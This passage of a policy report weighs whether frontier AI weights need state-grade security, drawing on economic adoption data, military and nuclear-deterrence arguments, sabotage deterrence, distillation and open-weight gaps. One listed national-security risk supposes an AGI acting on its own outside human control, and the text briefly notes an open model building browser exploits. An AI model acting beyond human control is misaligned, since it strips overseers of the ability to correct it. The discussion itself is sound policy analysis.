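In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would much shorten the delay between an invention and its economic gains. They point to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines. Narayanan's slides for the paper separate three stages: invention of a method, innovation that turns it into products, and diffusion as people and organizations adapt to them. A test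 of a model measures the first stage and reveals little about the other two.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in "AGI is not a milestone" (May 2025) that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. If they are right, an official who picks a level and calls it strategic is setting a cutoff within a gradual increase in impact.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this combines several separate claims. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that doesn't mean AI is like earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still have an unprecedented result. This seems right, but a gradual rise in value still provides no natural place for a threshold, however high the value eventually gets. Governments often set limits on things that vary continuously, such as driving speed, but they have to justify the number they choose on other grounds.

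Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Some of today's use is close to that. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that in August 2026, one in five US workers said AI was doing work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

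### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. At first it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent said yes at the start and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent, so the two series should not be read as one. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise on the new question from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the data by company size and found a much higher rate, 40.7 percent, among businesses with 250 or more employees.

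Executives report wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The executives themselves used it an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Far fewer businesses report effects from AI than report using it. Nine in ten of those executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. But Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is about 0.47 percent a year, roughly seven times Acemoglu's annual rate.

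These figures are good evidence that better models don't raise output by themselves. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet three quarters of American businesses still said they had not used it in the past two weeks. The figures are much weaker evidence about a near-AGI model. A chatbot user has to work out what to ask and what to do with the answer, while a model that works like a remote employee could take on assignments in the form managers already give them. The surveys also count a company whose owner drafts one email with AI the same as one that gives agents most of its programming. And both camps expected small effects at this stage, so finding them doesn't help us decide which is right.

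### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a lead over a rival, and the economic value of a lead depends on how long it lasts and how fast the model makes an economy grow. Suppose one of two equally large economies gets a near-AGI model ten months before the other, which is the upper end of Amodei's January 2025 estimate of the Chinese lag. If the model raises productivity by 12 percent over a decade at an even pace, the first economy will be about 1 percent larger when the second gets its model. The gap would be smaller in practice, because adoption usually starts slowly.

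A ten-month lead is worth more when the leader's economy is growing faster. In a RAND simulation, annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average, and 2.6 points higher at the median, when AI could replace people entirely than when it could only assist them. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that the AI is safe and that businesses deploy it successfully. With the average difference in growth, a ten-month lead is worth about 3 percent of output. If the leader grows at 20 percent a year and the rival at 3 percent, the lead is worth about 14 percent.

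One percent of American output is around $300 billion a year, far more than the cost of protecting a file. But a theft would cost the United States less than $300 billion a year, because American businesses could keep using the original. The direct losses would be sales that American AI companies would have made. A rival would also grow richer sooner, which matters to the extent that it turns the money into power. A gap of 1 to 3 percent is worth having, but it isn't decisive in any sense that Aschenbrenner or the US-China Commission meant. The economic argument for a decisive advantage therefore needs something like GATE's growth rates, a lead of many years, or a rival that can't put the model to use.

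Because the economic gains depend on adoption, they would appear in GDP and the Census Bureau's surveys years too late for an official to use them as a trigger. She has to judge what a model could do if businesses used it widely, for instance by testing it on samples of paid work. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests looking at how many kinds of work the model can do more cheaply than people, since weak links in other work would limit the gains from excelling at a few kinds. By that standard, a model that excels at mathematics and programming could fall short of the threshold, while a less impressive model that does manual and visual work reliably could pass it.

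Although weak links limit the economic value of AI, they make its hazards worse. Jones points out that an attacker needs to break only one link to do great damage, so an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. This is another reason to expect that a model will often cross a hazard threshold before its economic value justifies state-grade security.

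## Checking the claim of military advantage

A country can become more powerful without becoming much richer, so slow economic gains would not rule out a large military advantage. A general model could add to military power by speeding up weapons research, improving planning and intelligence, or making weapons cheap enough to use in great numbers. All three also require things a model can't supply, such as test ranges, factories and trained crews.

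It helps to separate this claim from the other reasons for worrying about AGI. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarized for a Senate subcommittee a paper that he had written with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. They thought AGI might cause five problems:

- Wonder weapons: a state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back in kind.
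- Systemic shifts: armed forces adopt AGI widely, and this changes what wins wars, for instance by making it easier to find forces than to hide them.
- Empowered nonexperts: a model teaches amateurs to develop dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: an AGI acts on its own, outside human control.
- Instability: countries race for AGI, and the fear of losing makes conflict more likely.

Empowered nonexperts and artificial entities are hazards, and so is Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, since a hazard threshold for cyberattacks would cover it. Instability could arise even if AGI brought no advantage, because states act on what they believe about their rivals. Systemic shifts are therefore the problem that most clearly calls for a general-capability threshold. On these shifts, Mitre argued that adoption has mattered more than invention for armed forces, as Jeffrey Ding argued for economies.

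### Weapons research

A model that can do engineering helps most with design. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, even without better robots. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and office work such as finance, contracts and legal compliance takes 21 to 22 percent. Production, including technicians, materials and components, takes the other 31 to 51 percent.

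On those figures, free research and office work would cut total costs by only a half to two thirds. To cut total costs to a tenth, the companies would also have to reduce production costs by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks components can become much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for engineering and qualification testing. A model can plan those tests and write up the results, but someone still has to test a real device on a vibration table.

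### Planning and intelligence

Planning and intelligence need the least new equipment, because armed forces already own the sensors. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. A model could analyze all of it, and a rival might not notice the improvement, since nothing visible would change.

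Better information can decide a battle. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, describes the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

A model can only reason from the data it receives, and an enemy will try to corrupt that data. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes decoys, deployed by both Russia and Ukraine, that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. AI could make such deception more convincing but also easier to detect, so it is hard to predict whether those using it or those trying to detect it will gain more. Commanders also have to trust the model's advice enough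 to act on it, and officers need training to recognize when it is wrong.

### Cheaper mass

A general model could design drones and missiles, write the software that lets them navigate without a pilot, and do much of the office work of producing and supplying them. But it can't make motors, batteries or explosives without factories. In the Second World War, American industry produced more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe trace this kind of mass production partly to the electrification of factories, which had begun decades earlier.

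A war fought with large numbers of cheap weapons may favor China. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that China is better than the United States at building things, and that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. If so, an American lead in models could be a lead in designing weapons that China can make in larger numbers. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) list quantity versus quality as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape. They suggest that American forces might have to change important parts of how they operate to take full advantage of AI.

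### How electricity changed armed forces

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is much more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. Ding and Dafoe examined what the comparison with electricity implies. They argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly, through many small applications, and indirectly, by making industry more productive, and that the largest effects come only after a long delay.

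Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, not the rays that observers in the 1890s expected would destroy armies. Armed forces were also slow to adopt the new equipment. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which one position aims and fires a ship's guns together. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

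Submarines spread much faster than electrification. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. Ding and Dafoe used this contrast to explain why Russia fell so far behind Britain in electrification. Russia had 18 submarines before the First World War and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. General poverty or a conservative officer corps should have left it just as far behind in submarines, so neither explains the gap. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and when the war cut off imports of transformers and measuring instruments, its factories could not replace them.

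Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Horowitz had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly between countries and narrow the gaps in military power. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a stolen model would be worth much more to a country with a large AI industry, such as China, than to North Korea.

They also estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. This estimate is the weakest part of their argument, because it rests on one case and they finished the paper in 2022. They acknowledge that AI differs from electricity in that it can act autonomously, and they cite some evidence that newer technologies produce benefits sooner. A near-AGI model might also supply some of the skill that armies lacked when they electrified, but it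 would do less to overcome resistance from officers who see a new system as a threat to their authority.

### Military use in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces have begun to use general models. According to Foreign Affairs, the US defense department launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025. The Trumpet's *The War Over AI Warfare* reports that in January 2026 American special operations forces used Anthropic's model Claude, together with the software company Palantir, in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked the department about the operation and did not get a satisfactory answer. In a letter of January 9, the department insisted on models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

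This shows that the department has adopted the models, but not yet that they give it an advantage. Employees who are given a chatbot don't necessarily work better with it. The raid's success is weak evidence of how much Claude contributed, because the opponent was much weaker and nobody ran the same raid without Claude. The department's insistence on unrestricted use does suggest that officials value the models, or expect to.

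Drones that recognize targets by themselves don't show that general models give a military advantage. OpenAI classes image recognition and late-phase targeting as narrow applications, separate from the general models that plan and reason. An army could test for an advantage from general models by running exercises in which only some headquarters have one, then comparing how fast each headquarters plans and how often it wins against an opponent trying to deceive it.

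### The Gulf War comparison

By Aschenbrenner's figures, the US-led coalition in the Gulf War lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

The coalition had already built these weapons in quantity and trained its crews to use them, so the 20 to 30 year lead that Aschenbrenner counts was in equipment on the battlefield. A country with more advanced AI models is at first ahead only in the laboratory.

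The time needed to build weapons and train crews delays the military advantage from AI but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose AI speeds up weapons design tenfold, but production and training still take five years. A country with a two-year lead in AI gets its new weapons after five years, and its rival gets similar ones two years later. The leader would be far superior for those two years, but the rival would have had five years to see the danger and respond. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production too, so his comparison depends on progress in robotics as well as in AI models.

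A state can also win battles without getting its way. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and the Taliban, but lost both wars after a couple of decades of trying to impose its preferences.

### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons. A nuclear power deters attack by making sure enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on any issue over which Russia would risk nuclear war. A lead in AI that left this kind of deterrence intact would fall well short of the complete dominance Aschenbrenner predicted.

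Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably break deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy examined three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, and shooting down the missiles after launch. They think all three will probably remain too uncertain for a leader to risk.

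An attacker has to find nuclear weapons to destroy them. Radar barely works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, China and Russia move missiles around on trucks, and they can hide them with netting, build decoys or drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Even a very high success rate against each weapon is not enough to disarm a rival. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 percent. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike, because a test against real submarines or command networks could look like the start of a war.

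Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to respond with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, but he expects states to use AI to defend their systems too.

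Winter-Levy cited plans for an American missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Pimpale replies that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals so far. A country with very cheap engineering could launch enough radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines and follow trucks on land. It could also deploy enough underwater drones to keep track of the submarines once they were spotted. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he thinks would weaken the taboo against a first strike.

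His figures don't quite support the conclusion about missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending contest. He supposes that AI lowers the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. A much richer country could still win the contest at equal prices, but its rival could add decoys, which are often far cheaper than interceptors.

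Strategists also disagree about whether the attacker needs complete success. The usual academic view is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons is pointless, because the other 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation" instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that standard, AI could give an attacker a meaningful advantage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

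Lalwani and Winter-Levy make an exception for a rapid intelligence explosion, because a leader might act before its rivals can adapt. They expect testing, military doctrine and political caution to slow the leader even then, but they concede that an explosion could change their conclusion. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a lead of a few years in a gradual race than against Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months.

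### Sabotage as a deterrent

A lead in AI could also matter a great deal without overcoming nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance too. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure might give a state subnuclear dominance.

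Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a competitor close to superintelligence has two reasons for alarm. The competitor may control the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of it. The state would not wait to find out which, and it can threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They argue that if every power expects this response, none will dare to bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, data centers far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is going on inside them.

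One objection is that a state can't deter progress it can't observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, there will probably be no equivalent evidence for superintelligence, and DeepSeek's progress took people by surprise.

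*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI research institute MIRI, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a determined project. A red line is a kind of general-capability threshold, so the charge of vagueness applies to it too. The consequences are worse here because the two officials who disagree about whether a model is near AGI would work for rival governments, and one of them might order an attack.

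Some critics also reject the premise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents the theory as an example of hype about military AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the theory, arguing that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a rival with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could gain overwhelming weapons.

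Other strategists agree that the danger is real but propose a different response. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider a race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage a serious security risk in itself. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress.

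Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights from rogue actors such as terrorists. State-grade security, which would also keep out China's intelligence services, would make it harder for China to see how far an American project had got or to disrupt it secretly. China would then have to choose between accepting American assurances and physically attacking the data centers. An official who finds the sabotage theory plausible therefore has a reason to pair SL5 with some agreed way of showing rivals what a project is doing, even though any such arrangement gives spies something they could exploit.

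## Estimating what a rival would gain from stolen weights

The fourth premise of the argument for state-grade security is that a rival that steals the weights eliminates the lead. How far that is true depends on how well the rival can run the model on enough chips, adapt it to its own hardware, put it to work, and replace it when it goes out of date.

### Running the model

Almost any state could run one copy of a stolen model. Suppose the model is as large as the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 35 chips. Running the model would take somewhat more, because each conversation also uses memory.

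Running enough copies to matter to a whole country is much harder. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States, and about 10 percent to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of one of China's largest AI data centers, then used the power supply to estimate its chips. They estimated its computing power at about 81,000 H100s, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American data center has about 14 times as much.

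Memory is an even tighter limit for chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that holds a model while it runs) as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Electricity is less of a problem. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power buildout that could help China narrow the gap with the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States, little more than twice the 24-plus gigawatts in China. China is therefore likely to run short of chips before it runs short of electricity.

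A chip that runs the stolen model can't run a Chinese model at the same time, so the theft would give China better AI workers but not more of them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, but argues that the more important lead is in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. With equally good models, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much AI. This is reassuring about the economy, where the number of AI workers matters, but less so about weapons design or hacking, where a few thousand copies might be enough.

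### Renting chips abroad

China also uses chips that it doesn't own. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, Chinese access to foreign cloud services is equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, based on Cottier and Bye's figures. China also gets chips through smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

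A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule should stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

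The rule will greatly reduce what China can gain from a stolen model if the government enforces it. China could still gain something, because 760 H100s could hold about 20 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and each copy can serve many users. A spy agency might not want to put stolen weights in a foreign data center, but rented chips can take over ordinary work and free chips in China for the stolen model. The rule also formally abolished an export control category for model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

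### Adapting the model and putting it to work

American companies design the software that runs their models to work on American chips. A thief with Chinese chips has to rewrite much of it, using tools that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The rewriting should delay an experienced company by months at most, since Chinese engineers already run very large models, and a stolen model that programs well could help rewrite the software.

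The need for secrecy may slow adoption more. If a Chinese company sold access to the stolen model, its American developer might recognize it. The Chinese government could hide the theft by using the model only in intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, but then businesses would gain nothing from it. Theft is therefore more useful for military purposes than for broad economic growth, which takes years of adoption.

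### How far behind China is

A rival can gain at most the difference in capability between the stolen model and its own. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best American models, in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

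But K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' testers. American companies have also released stronger models since July. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the overall American lead was six to nine months.

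China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure measures performance rather than time, so it might still represent many months of work if the best models all score close to the top of a test.

A reasonable estimate is that a rival would gain six to nine months in general ability from stolen weights, and less in some kinds of programming. All these comparisons use announced models, so a thief who took a model before its release would also gain the months left until release.

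### How the gain fades

Suppose China is eight months behind, steals the best American model on the day it is finished, and can use it immediately. Both countries then keep improving their own models at the same speed as before. The table shows how many months of progress each model is ahead of or behind the stolen one.

| Months after the theft | Best American model | China's own best model | Best model China can use | Gain from the theft |
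|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 (stolen) | 8 months |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | 0 (stolen) | 6 months |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 (stolen) | 4 months |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 (either) | None |

China's gain starts at eight months and falls to zero over the next eight months, averaging four months over that period. If China had been only four months behind, its gain would have averaged two months over a four-month period, which is a quarter as much in total. The total gain is proportional to the square of the gap, so a modest narrowing of the gap makes theft much less valuable. For the same reason, China loses about 60 percent of the total gain if it needs three months to get the stolen model working.

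A rival could sustain its gain by stealing each new model. State-grade security is therefore worth more for preventing repeated thefts than for protecting any one model's weights.

The estimate also changes if the stolen model can do AI research, which is Aschenbrenner's worst case. China would then improve its own models faster, and it could keep that gain after the stolen model became outdated.

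The United States might still regain part of its lead, because AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, eight months after the theft China would have made as much progress as the Americans made in their first 4.2 months, so it would be 3.8 months behind and the gap would still be growing. Without the theft, China would have started eight months behind with worse AI researchers, so the theft would have a large and lasting effect.

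The figure of 1.9 is very uncertain, and it compares one company with another. If the Chinese government combined the chips of four such companies, it would have slightly more computing power than the American company. Aschenbrenner also thought that China might build data centers faster than the United States and take fewer precautions, so catching up might be enough for it to win. He wanted a lead of one to two years, to allow time to make superintelligence safe, and feared that a lead of one to two months would be too short to do any of that work. The current gap is between those two leads, and a successful theft could shrink it toward one to two months.

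### Algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner thought companies needed AGI-level security for algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for weights. A model finished in 2024 would be obsolete by the time anyone built AGI, but a training method discovered that year might still be in use. He expected a country without the new methods to be stuck once internet text ran short, however many chips it had.

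To estimate the value of these secrets, he assumed in *Situational Awareness* that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Two years of unpublished methods would then be worth as much as having about ten times as many chips, and four years about a hundred times as many. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls had tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies.

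These figures assume that the rival doesn't find the methods on its own. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the four months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were worth only about as much as having 50 percent more chips. This is a single case, and the outputs of American models may have helped DeepSeek. But it suggests that the value of a secret depends on how soon a competitor would have discovered it, which is very hard to know in advance.

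Stolen methods and stolen weights are useful to different countries. Training a model with a stolen method takes a strong AI industry and many chips, but a country with a few dozen chips can run a stolen model. Russia or North Korea would therefore usually prefer the weights, while China could use both.

Algorithmic secrets are hard to cover with a general-capability threshold, because the threshold applies to a model and the secret can exist before the model does. An official can't test a method for its economic and military value. She could require a company to protect its research once it has trained a model above a certain level, assuming its next methods will also be valuable. But that rule would miss a small company that made a breakthrough before it had trained anything large.

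### Distillation

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation. If those answers include the original model's reasoning, the new model can learn from that too.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around American companies' ban on users in China by going through gray-market resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the six companies' AI development and made it significantly faster and cheaper.

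China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). Both governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. The United States objects to the scale of the distillation and the evasion involved, and the commerce ministry did not address the claim about transfer stations in its statement.

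The advisory is better evidence that the companies collected the data than of how much the data helped them. It doesn't estimate how good their models would have been without it. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

The agencies also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect the data and train on it. If they are right, distillation can pass on some abilities very quickly, though most of K3's training must have happened earlier.

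Distillation makes guarding weights less valuable because it works even when the weights are perfectly secure. It has presumably already narrowed the gap of six to nine months, which leaves less for a thief to gain. If American companies manage to stop distillation, Chinese models will probably fall further behind, and a thief would gain more from stealing the weights.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a poor substitute for stealing the weights in several cases. A rival can't distill a model that nobody outside its developer can use, so the weights of an unreleased AI researcher would be as valuable as Aschenbrenner feared. The copied abilities may also be shallow. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak results at hacking. A rival also still has to train a large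 model of its own on the answers, which most countries can't do.

### Openly released weights

A rival can download a model whose weights are public instead of stealing it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Stealing a closed model's weights is therefore valuable only to the extent that the model is better than the best open one.

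That margin is fairly small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open model was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Open models already have serious capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

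Open models reduce the gain from stolen weights most for countries that can't train a frontier model. North Korea might gain years of progress by stealing an American model if there were no open models, but because there are, it gains about half a year. Its main problem is still getting the chips to run the model.

They also give an official a reason to put an end date on a security requirement. If an open model matches a protected one seven months later, there is little point in keeping the older model's weights at SL5. The rule could allow protection to be relaxed once independent tests show that an open model is as good. The official would have to check more than the average score, since the closed model might still be far ahead in one militarily important skill.

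Stolen weights would be worth more to a rival if open models fell further behind. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and their developers could decide to keep the next generation private. If AI research speeds up, a half-year lead could also become a much larger difference in ability, and then even a short period of secrecy would be worth paying for.

Some developers want to publish their frontier models' weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights on July 27, so guarding them after the announcement would have protected them for 11 days. If an American company did the same with a model above a general-capability threshold, a security requirement would achieve almost nothing unless the government also banned publication.

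## What happened when computer exports were controlled by general performance

From the early 1990s until 2006, the United States decided which computers needed an export license mainly by their speed, to keep powerful ones from rivals. A fast computer could model a nuclear explosion, forecast the weather or process a bank's accounts, and officials couldn't tell from the hardware which use a buyer had in mind. So they used speed as a stand-in for the military uses that worried them.

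### The Cold War embargo

Controls based on computer performance grew out of much broader export controls. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explained to Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the members kept a common list of controlled goods and that the committee could block a member's sale. Until the mid-1980s the US government controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country, so it had little need to measure their performance.

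In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that these controls had worked remarkably well. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, about ten years older, had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

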